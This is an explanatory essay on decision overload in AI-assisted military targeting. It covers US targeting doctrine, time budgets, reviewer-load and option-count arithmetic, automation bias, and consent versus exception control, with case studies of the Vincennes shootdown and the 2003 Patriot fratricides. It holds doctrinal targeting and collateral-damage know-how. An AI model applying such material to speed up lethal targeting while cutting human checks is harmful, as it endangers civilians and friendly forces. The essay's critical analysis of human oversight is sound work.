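# Decision overload in AI-assisted targeting: too little time, too many options, or no acceptable option

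## What a targeting decision asks of a person, and three ways it can be too much

Targeting is the military process of selecting targets and matching a suitable response to each. *Joint Publication 3-60* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) distinguishes two kinds by the time available. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about beforehand, usually 24 to 96 hours ahead according to *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up or move during an operation. In both kinds, an analyst or software proposes a target, called a nomination, and a person with the authority to decide approves or refuses it.

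Software now does much of the work that leads up to that approval. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. (Some writers use the term more broadly. CSET, in *Beyond Targeting*, a publication of the Georgetown University research centre, includes software that acts on information as well.)

This arrangement works only if the person can do their share of it. Decision overload means they can't, because they have too little time for each decision, too many options to compare, or no option that would both work and stay within the rules. A wrong decision can kill many people. US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing at least 157 people according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026).

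### From finding a target to assessing the strike

US doctrine describes a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance, staff develop and prioritise targets, analysts work out which weapons or other means could affect them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the missions, and staff assess the results. Inside the fifth phase runs a faster sequence for dynamic targets. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still includes both. In the account of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the fast sequence goes like this:

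1. **Find.** Sensors pick up something that might be a target. Staff pursue it, pass it to the deliberate process, keep looking, or drop it, in some cases onto the no-strike list.
2. **Fix.** Operators point more sensors at it, confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and estimate how long it will stay open to attack.
3. **Track.** They keep it in view and update that estimate. If they lose it, they usually have to repeat the fix and sometimes the find.
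4. **Target.** Staff check it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may fire). They formulate ways of striking it, estimate the collateral damage and clear the area of friendly forces. Someone then approves an option.
5. **Engage.** The order goes out and a unit strikes, watching for changes that would affect the decision.
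6. **Assess.** Staff make a first estimate of the damage and, if need be, recommend another strike.

Most of the deliberation happens in the fourth step, which, according to the doctrine, can take a long time because there are so many requirements to satisfy. Staff may start parts of it early, alongside the other steps. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can go through nearly the whole sequence by itself, with a much shorter approval.

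Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, finds that decision-support systems are used mainly in target development, capabilities analysis and mission execution, where they combine satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, identify patterns of movement and contribute to estimates of collateral damage. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from Israel's reported practice that such systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets.

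Lowrance and colleagues propose a fuller division of labour. Software would scan sensor feeds to find, fix and track targets, pair each target with the best available shooter, and check whether the strike endangers friendly forces or civilians. Only people would give the final validation and authorisation. If a force adopts this plan, every step speeds up except that final one, where a person is accountable for the result, so work builds up at that step.

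### What the approving person must establish

Before anyone engages a target, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), someone has to answer five questions. In plain words:

- Do we have a positive identification of the target?
- Are there civilians, protected buildings, human shields or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
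- Could a different weapon, or a different way of using this one, spare them and still do the job?
- If not, how many civilians do we expect to kill or injure?
- Is that harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and do the rules require a higher commander to decide?

The Joint Targeting School's syllabus lists a later edition of this instruction, so details may have changed. The questions are essentially about identity, lawfulness, expected civilian harm and the choice of a suitable weapon.

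The target has to be identified first. Without an identification the damage estimate stops, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff note in the same instruction that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. A careful casualty estimate is no protection if it concerns the wrong building. Allies agree less on when identification has to happen. Italy entered a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) stating that identification belongs in the execution phase only for dynamic targets. The timing matters because an identification that was correct when made may be wrong a few days later.

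The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises the rules as four conditions for a lawful attack: the attacker must use a permitted weapon and method, strike a lawful target, avoid excessive incidental harm, and take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, reproduced in Queguiner's inventory of the attacker's duties, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target.

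Analysts estimate civilian harm in levels. At the lowest level, an analyst draws a generous hazard area around the target. If nothing civilian lies inside it, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon and its use shrink the area, and checks again. The analyst estimates the number of casualties only at the fifth level. Changing the weapon changes the hazard area, so the analyst goes back and forth between choosing a weapon and estimating harm.

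All this takes time, and the instruction allows for situations where time is short. A forward observer or an aircrew can make a quick field estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that can increase risk, and say commanders typically do not authorise the refined fourth-level analysis for it. Under time pressure, people in the field therefore lose some of the analysis that might have shown them a less harmful way to strike.

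Some militaries also save time by setting a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may need no higher approval. Dorsey objects that the law requires a judgement of each case in its context, and that a fixed threshold lets a commander approve a strike by comparing two figures, without much thought.

### Too little time for each decision

The time budget of a decision is the time between learning of a situation and the last moment at which a decision still matters. That last moment comes before the target leaves, since someone still has to send the order and the weapon still has to arrive:

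time budget = time until the target leaves − time to send the order − time for the weapon to arrive

Everything that leads up to the decision has to fit inside the budget:

wait for a reviewer + identification + legal check + weapon choice and harm estimate + final judgement ≤ time budget

In an invented example, a missile launcher will probably drive off 20 minutes after a drone first spots it. Sending the order and flying the weapon take 6 minutes, which leaves 14 for everything before that. The detection waits 3 minutes for a reviewer, identification takes 4, the legal check takes 2, and the weapon choice and harm estimate take 4. One minute remains for the judgement itself. When two steps run at the same time, only the longer one counts towards the total, so doctrine encourages staff to overlap them.

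Software can help with this sum. An earlier detection lengthens the budget, and faster weapon matching shortens one of the terms. But software can also lengthen the wait, because it finds more targets for the same people to check. Reviewer load measures how bad that gets:

reviewer load = (nominations per hour × hours per review) ÷ number of reviewers

Suppose 60 nominations arrive each hour, a review takes five minutes (one twelfth of an hour) and there are four reviewers. The load is 60 × 1/12 ÷ 4 = 1.25. The reviewers can finish 48 an hour, so the backlog grows by 12 an hour. After one hour, a nomination at the back of the queue waits 12/48 of an hour, or 15 minutes, which is more than the total time available for the launcher. After eight hours, 96 nominations are waiting and the delay is two hours.

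A fifth reviewer would bring the load down to exactly 1, which leaves no slack for when nominations come in bursts. A sixth would bring it to 0.83. Cutting each review from five minutes to four would also bring the load to 1 without adding staff, but one of the checks would have to be a minute shorter.

Lowrance and colleagues describe the same bottleneck. A satellite sweep near an enemy base might yield up to thousands of detections within seconds, all of which then wait for an analyst. The four reviewers above would need almost 21 hours to clear one thousand. The paper proposes a controller that determines how much human checking each detection gets, based on the classifier's confidence in the detection and a risk tolerance that the commander sets on a dial. People verify every stage when both are low, but when both are high, the detection goes straight to the final human authorisation.

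This would cut the queue for re-inspection, but the confidence score comes from the same classifier whose mistakes the check is meant to catch. The paper acknowledges that classifiers err on images unlike their training data, such as half-hidden vehicles in winter when the training images showed exposed ones in summer. The score won't necessarily drop when this happens. Whatever skips the earlier checks also still needs final authorisation, so part of the queue moves there. The paper proposes spreading the authority to give it over more officers and echelons. It presents a design and leaves experiments to future work.

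Some time limits come from the enemy and can be unavoidable, as when a launcher is about to fire. Others come from one's own side, as when a headquarters wants a certain number of strikes a day. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse a failure to take precautions.

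### Too many options to compare

A course of action, or option for short, is a plan that states which forces and weapons do what, when and by which route. The decision space is the set of all options open at a given moment, whether or not anyone has listed them. It grows very quickly even in a stripped-down version of the problem. Suppose a commander has w distinct weapons and t targets, and can send each weapon to one target or hold it back. Each weapon then has t + 1 possible uses. The choice for one weapon does not restrict the choice for another, so the number of assignments is

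(t + 1)^w

With three weapons and three targets, there are 4^3 = 64 possible assignments, because each weapon can go to one of the three targets or stay unused. A staff could write these out on a sheet of paper. With ten weapons and ten targets, there are 11^10, or about 26 billion, and a person checking one per second without sleeping would need about 820 years. These counts leave out timing and routes. If each of the ten weapons could also leave in either of two time slots, it would have 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 possible uses, and the total would be about 17 trillion.

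Most of these assignments are useless. Many pair a weapon with a target outside its range or aim all ten weapons at one truck, and the rules of engagement exclude others. So the raw count exaggerates the burden on the person, which depends on how many serious candidates remain and how long it takes to tell them apart.

Software can search a space of this size, partly because good search methods rule out whole groups of options without examining each one. It can also produce acceptable plans in far greater numbers than anyone can read. In DASH 2, a US Air Force experiment, software generated thousands of options. At one minute per option, a commander with the 14-minute budget above could inspect only 14, leaving no time for questions of identity or law.

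A person or a program therefore has to shorten the list, and the ranking rule determines much of what the commander considers. Ranking is an old practice. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, target staffs normally prepare several weapon solutions for each target, list them in order of effectiveness, and include collateral damage estimates. A commander can read a handful of solutions in full, but if there are thousands, a slower option that would have spared the house next door may be ranked 300th, and the commander will never see it.

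### No viable option

A viable option is one that would work and breaks no rule or limit in force. Some problems are infeasible, meaning that no single option meets all these requirements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on collateral damage describes a balance between risk to the mission, risk to friendly forces and risk to civilians. Each further level of analysis adds restrictions that protect civilians but can raise the other two risks. If a bunker stands next to a clinic, for example, a small bomb might spare the clinic but fail to get through the bunker's roof, while a bomb big enough to get through would wreck the clinic.

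Under US doctrine, as set out by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, planners inform the component commander (the head of the air, land or maritime force, for example) when forces cannot engage a target or meet an objective. The commander can then change the desired effect, look for other means, or accept that the objective will go unmet in this cycle. It may also be necessary to ask the joint force commander to change the objective or the priorities. The law also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack on discovering that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm is excessive, as Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* explains. Holding every weapon back is sometimes the right choice, although it is only one of the 26 billion possible assignments for ten weapons and ten targets.

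To the person deciding, an infeasible problem looks a lot like a hard one. If nobody has found a good plan after ten minutes, there may be none, or the search may need more time. People may keep searching until time runs out, or settle for the least bad plan they have found. Software that always returns its highest-ranked option makes this worse, because that option looks like a recommendation even when every plan is unacceptable. It would be more useful for the software to report that no plan meets all the limits and to identify the limit that prevents one. Somebody with authority then has to decide whether to relax that limit. A headquarters can change its own timetable, but it cannot waive the prohibition on excessive civilian harm.

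These three kinds of overload often come together. A long list of options eats into the time budget, and so does a search that cannot succeed. Lack of time can also make a problem infeasible, for instance when the smaller bomb exists but hangs under an aircraft 40 minutes away. The remedies still differ, and applying the wrong one can do harm:

- More reviewers, fewer nominations or a longer window will relieve a shortage of time. They do little for a commander with forty nearly identical plans.
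- A shorter and better-chosen list helps that commander. It is no help if every plan on it is unlawful.
- Generating more plans helps a staff that has overlooked a good one. It hurts a staff with three minutes left.

### Overload and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. It concerns how a person treats the machine, whereas overload concerns how much the task demands of them. A reviewer with one nomination and all afternoon to check it can still approve it with little scrutiny because the software has usually been right. Even a sceptical reviewer will also miss errors if a new nomination arrives every minute, because there isn't time to check each one properly.

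The literature does not always distinguish overload from automation bias. Dorsey gives an example of automation bias in which target lists are so vast and time so short that staff skip verification entirely. Overload seems the better description, at least at first, because even an unbiased person would run out of time. Human Rights Watch treats speed and scale as one problem and automation bias as another. In principle, an experimenter could separate the two by giving reviewers more time. If the reviewers begin to catch errors, time was the constraint. If they keep approving at the same rate, either they trust the machine too much or they have nothing independent to check it against.

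Overload can make the bias worse, though. Operators tend to supervise automated systems in whatever way takes the least mental effort, according to *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an article from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power. They have the least effort to spare when the queue is longest. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* similarly warns that faster targeting encourages reliance on unverified output. Dorsey adds the problem of anchoring, in which an early figure pulls later judgements towards it. A commander who sees the software's casualty estimate first may stay close to it even when new information suggests a different figure, and one without time to form a separate estimate has nothing else to rely on. These arguments about mechanism are plausible, but measuring the strength of the effect takes experiments.

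### Consent and exception

The damage from overload depends on what happens to a nomination that nobody has reviewed. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves, while under management by exception it acts unless a person stops it in time. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey that orders five types of interaction from most human control to most machine control, and both arrangements fall between its extremes.

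The four reviewers in the earlier example, with their load of 1.25, receive 12 more nominations an hour than they can review. Under consent, those nominations wait and no strike follows, so targets are missed, and there may be friendly casualties if those targets shoot first. Under exception, the same nominations go ahead without anyone having looked at them once the deadline for a veto passes. JAPCC favour consent because it keeps the operator actively engaged and so works against automation bias, except when there is almost no time, which is also when a person is least able to use a veto.

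Decision-support systems, by definition, operate by consent, but this holds only as long as approval involves a check. Reviewers who keep up with 60 nominations an hour by approving the ones they have not read still formally follow the consent procedure, but in practice a nomination goes ahead unless they happen to notice something about it.

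## USS Vincennes, 1988: identifying an aircraft within minutes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on its regular route from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the aircraft accurately, but no software nominated it as a target. The crew had to identify it themselves, and they had about seven minutes to do so during a gun battle.

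Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings, with comments by two superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. Fogarty could compare the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The tapes did not preserve what the captain and his two senior officers did at their consoles, so it is uncertain what those consoles displayed.

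### From take-off to missile launch

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking shipping in the Persian Gulf. That morning Vincennes went north to support the frigate Montgomery, which had been watching 13 Iranian gunboats. At about 06:15 UTC (09:45 in Iran) one group of boats fired on the cruiser's helicopter, and at 06:43 both ships opened fire on approaching boats. Four minutes later the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Distances below are in nautical miles from Vincennes, and altitudes are from the ship's own system.

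| Time (UTC) | Distance | Altitude | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | just after take-off | Radar picks up the aircraft. An operator enters it as "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor looks at the civil timetable. |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The crew challenge an Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft 64 miles to the west. It answers that it is on a search mission and will stay away. |
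| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | Vincennes sends the airliner a first warning, on the military distress frequency. |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | Warnings begin on the civil distress frequency. The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14. The forward gun jams. |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Vincennes tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the "F-14" turns away. Headquarters agrees, but wants a warning first. |
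| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain, Will Rogers, holds his fire. The crew point a fire-control radar at the aircraft. |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | The frigate Sides sends the last warning on the civil frequency. Soon afterwards a petty officer on Vincennes reports that the aircraft is descending. |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Vincennes launches two missiles. They hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet. |

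When the gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots so that its other gun could fire. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fought the ship. Rogers was also responsible for Montgomery and, from 06:51, for Sides.

According to Fogarty, about 3 minutes 40 seconds passed between Rogers learning of a possible threat and his decision to fire. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because he was focused on the gunboats until the aircraft was nearly within ten miles. Rogers had to decide before the supposed attacker came too close, since Iran had air-to-surface missiles with a range of up to 13 miles and his own missiles needed room to intercept. At 380 knots, an aircraft closes from 20 miles to 10 in about 95 seconds.

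### Correct data, wrong picture

The F-14 identification came from a reply by a transponder, a device on an aircraft that answers a radio query with a code. Civil aircraft reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, while Mode II is only for military aircraft. At 06:50 the identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was sending only its civil code, 6760.

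According to Fogarty, the supervisor's device received replies from a set distance, which did not change as the aircraft moved. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner had flown on, but the device was still receiving replies from near the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent one. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The main computer, which matched each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner. An operator still labeled it "F-14" on the large shared screen, which did not show that the label was based on a single doubtful reply.

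The altitude error is harder to explain. The petty officer who passed on track information announced over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and towards the end he was shouting. His own console showed it climbing. The air-defence officer, who sat beside Rogers, passed the report on as fact without looking down at his console, which also showed the aircraft climbing. Crist thought a quick glance would have corrected the error. The large screen could not show altitude, so Rogers depended on what people told him.

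By Crowe's account, the decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. That was long enough to glance at the altitude reading, which takes perhaps two seconds, but everyone's attention was on the boats, the noise and an overcrowded radio circuit. The air-defence officer also had to speak to headquarters about both the air and the surface fight, which left him less able to check anything himself.

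Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between tapes and testimony. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously bends new data to fit. The scenario was ready beforehand:

- Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas.
- Intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.
- Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April.
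- An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the US frigate Stark the year before.

The inquiry also considered the more ordinary possibility that the petty officer confused altitude with range, which was falling, or read out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Some of the testimony is also not evidence of what people saw before the launch. Several witnesses remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but the aircraft passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it. Stress probably did distort the crew's reading of the data, but the evidence for this comes partly from memories formed after the event.

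Past experience pointed the same way as the intelligence. In the month before, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. However, ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so these counts are a poor guide to the identity of an unknown aircraft climbing along an airway. In roughly the same month, 66 commercial flights used flight 655's route, according to the Islamic Republic of Iran's *Memorial* (1990), its written case before the International Court of Justice. The *Memorial* takes the number from the inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

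Some people read the aircraft correctly. An officer on Vincennes jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On Sides, about 18 miles away, crew members thought it was an airliner, and the captain judged it no threat because of its path, the lack of radar emissions, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Comparing the two captains isn't entirely fair to Rogers, since Sides was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

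### Warnings that nobody answered

Rogers took the aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings as a sign that it was hostile. Fogarty lists five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. According to UPI's (1988) report on ICAO's summary, ICAO counted seven military and four civil warnings, and found that the airliner had no equipment to receive the military frequency. It could therefore have heard only the four civil warnings, three from Vincennes and one from Sides. The crew had instructions to monitor the civil frequency at all times over the Gulf. ICAO thought they either weren't doing so early in the flight or didn't realise that the calls were for them.

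The second possibility is easy to believe because the calls on the civil frequency addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave a course, a speed and a position or distance. Only one challenge was specifically coded for the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, presumably the one from Sides, which included the transponder code. ICAO also found that Vincennes could not listen to the airliner's conversation with air traffic control, in which the crew made routine reports throughout.

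An attacker would not answer the warnings, but neither would an airliner whose crew did not know they were being addressed. The silence was therefore weak evidence of an attack, and repeating the same kind of warning could not make that evidence much stronger. Fogarty recommended that future warnings include the aircraft's transponder code and its position relative to a landmark.

### The official explanation and its critics

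In his first public account, Crowe said the aircraft was flying at over 500 miles an hour, diving, and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty found all three claims wrong. But Fogarty concluded that no one on the US side had been negligent and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. He judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer for not checking his reports. Crowe advised against the letter, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

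Crist and Crowe also disagreed about whether the errors mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted it. He argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile", the crew would have done much the same, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that Crowe told a press conference Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. On this view, the airliner had to be proved harmless before time ran out.

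If Crowe is right, a better display would have changed little, but Rogers's conduct is some evidence against Crowe's view. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, then waited because no radar signal from the aircraft confirmed that it was a fighter. Since missing evidence had already delayed him once, seeing clearly that the aircraft was climbing might have delayed him again.

Iran rejected the explanation that the crew had made an honest mistake under pressure. It argued that Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters and had the flight schedule on board, and that flight 655 was the only flight due to cross the Gulf from Bandar Abbas early that morning. It also complained that ICAO had relied heavily on a censored American report that ICAO's investigators mostly could not corroborate. These are one party's arguments, but the point about the timetable is strong, because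 the crew did have it and the flight's 27-minute delay should not be enough to rule out an airliner.

The ICAO Council's resolution of March 1989, reprinted in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), deplored the accidental destruction of the aircraft, which followed from "errors in identification", but did not condemn the United States. Some analysts instead blamed Rogers for being too aggressive, according to the encyclopaedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*. That criticism also concerns time, because a ship that pursues gunboats towards an enemy airfield has less time to identify whatever takes off from it. Another 20 miles of distance would have added about three minutes.

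### TADMUS and the display of evidence

Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large display and to find a way to make the transponder device follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he wanted some way to separate crucial data from the rest.

The Navy also began a longer research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), sponsored by the Office of Naval Research. One of its laboratories simulated the consoles of an Aegis combat information centre with six personal computers and measured how teams handled air-defence scenarios. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues report that in baseline tests, with demanding peacekeeping scenarios close to shore, existing systems served experienced decision-makers poorly, and the officers sometimes lost track of the situation.

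The researchers built a prototype display around two ways in which experienced people think. In one, a person recognises a familiar pattern and knows from experience what to do. In the other, a person looks for the explanation that best accounts for the evidence. The display had three main kinds of content, and it is easy to work out what each would have offered Rogers:

- **The track's history.** A plot of altitude would have shown a line that rose steadily from the airfield, and a spoken report of a descent would have clashed with it visibly.
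- **Evidence for and against each explanation.** Under "attacking F-14" there would have been one Mode II reply, a course towards the ship and no answer to warnings. Against it would have stood the steady climb, the civil code and the absence of fighter radar. Much of this would have appeared again under "airliner", the silence included.
- **The actions due.** The display would have reminded the crew which warnings and other steps came next, and which they had already taken.

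The designers put evidence beside actions because an officer who sees only the recommendation "engage" has to work out the reasons for it before checking it, which takes time. But a list of actions is also dangerous, because each completed warning brings the crew one step closer to firing, even if nobody has learned anything new about the aircraft.

Morrison and colleagues then studied the prototype with eight expert Navy tactical teams. Tests this small can show whether a display is usable and whether officers follow the situation better with it, but they can hardly show whether it prevents a rare and fatal misidentification. Suppose crews using the old display misidentify one contact in fifty, and each of the eight teams handles ten contacts. They would be expected to make one or two mistakes in total, so a run with no mistakes on the new display could easily be luck.

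*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes plans to combine the display with training in the programme's last phase. To tell the two effects apart, an experiment needs teams with the display alone, training alone, both and neither. The distinction matters for Vincennes because the air-defence officer already had the right altitude on his console and did not look at it.

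### What a display can do within a fixed time budget

A better display could more plausibly have corrected the mistaken altitude report than any other error on Vincennes. The captain could have read a rising altitude line on the shared screen in a second or two, without asking anyone. A full list of evidence would take longer. If reading it took ten seconds, it would fit easily into 3 minutes 40 seconds, but it would use up a third to a half of the time between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Such a list is therefore most useful early on, before anyone has settled on an explanation.

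A display would have listed the false transponder reply as evidence for an F-14, in the same format as the correct data, unless it also showed that the main computer held no such code. Fogarty's proposal to make the device that reads transponder replies follow the aircraft would prevent the error without taking any of the crew's time.

Some of the information Rogers needed was not available anywhere on the ship. He had no aircraft nearby to identify the airliner by sight and no access to its radio traffic. A well-designed screen can make such gaps obvious, but the officer still has to decide what to assume about an aircraft that remains unidentified when time runs out. The standing assumption on Vincennes was that such an aircraft was hostile.

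## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003: approving a classification in seconds

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, a computer classifies them, and its launchers fire missiles at the ones classed as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Unlike the crew of Vincennes, who had to identify an unknown aircraft themselves, the Patriot crews received a classification from their computer and had very little time to discover that it was wrong.

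The batteries' main job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, they had no assigned role against aircraft but could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Counting the two friendly aircraft, the batteries made 11 engagements, nearly one in five of them against their own side. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, without hurting anyone.

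### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and their missile hit the aircraft at nearly 18,000 feet, killing both men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

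Three things that could have corrected the mistake were missing:

- **The aircraft's reply.** Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, before engine start. The board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The likeliest cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have shown, so the crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying without IFF.
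- **A second code.** All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment.
- **The wider air picture.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

The board thought the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. But their absence may not have mattered much, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would also have disabled Mode 1. The lack of a wider air picture seems more important, because the board judged that having one would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

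The board also criticised the classification itself. The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, and its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land met these criteria. One of the characteristics was the lack of an IFF reply. The computer had already taken this into account, so the crew learned almost nothing new when they checked and saw no reply, although a reply could have exposed a mistake.

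According to the board, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But they had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It's hard to blame them for not waiting, because if the symbol had been right, a missile would have been heading for them.

US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated the shootdown. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a 2004 US defence department story, reports that the command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder, found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules among eight contributory factors. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because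 transponders will sometimes fail.

### The F/A-18

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns.

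On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's account in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery identified a track as an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected what it also took for a missile and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were targets. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, one of the pilots. In his last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003), White had listed American Patriot missiles among his top concerns.

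Hawley gives a different account of the last step. He says the tactical director in the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The standby rule was meant to add a human decision, but it made the order to prepare work as an order to fire. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire at that moment. The director believed the batteries were under management by consent, when they were under management by exception.

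There was probably no missile at all. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The interceptor flew toward the false track, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. If the two batteries' radars produced the false track together, the second battery's report did not confirm the first. IFF was probably of little help as well, since nobody expects a ballistic missile to answer a query.

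An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why the crews' approval added little

To overrule a classification, a crew needs evidence that the computer has not already used, a sense of how the computer goes wrong, and enough time to act on both. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide. It received no transponder reply from the aircraft, and its training had not focused on false alarms.

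The Army had not prepared Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), cites official guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default, and criticism that training consisted of rote drills and left out judgement. In some of the incidents, according to CSET, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. That person had formally consented, but in Hawley's view an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

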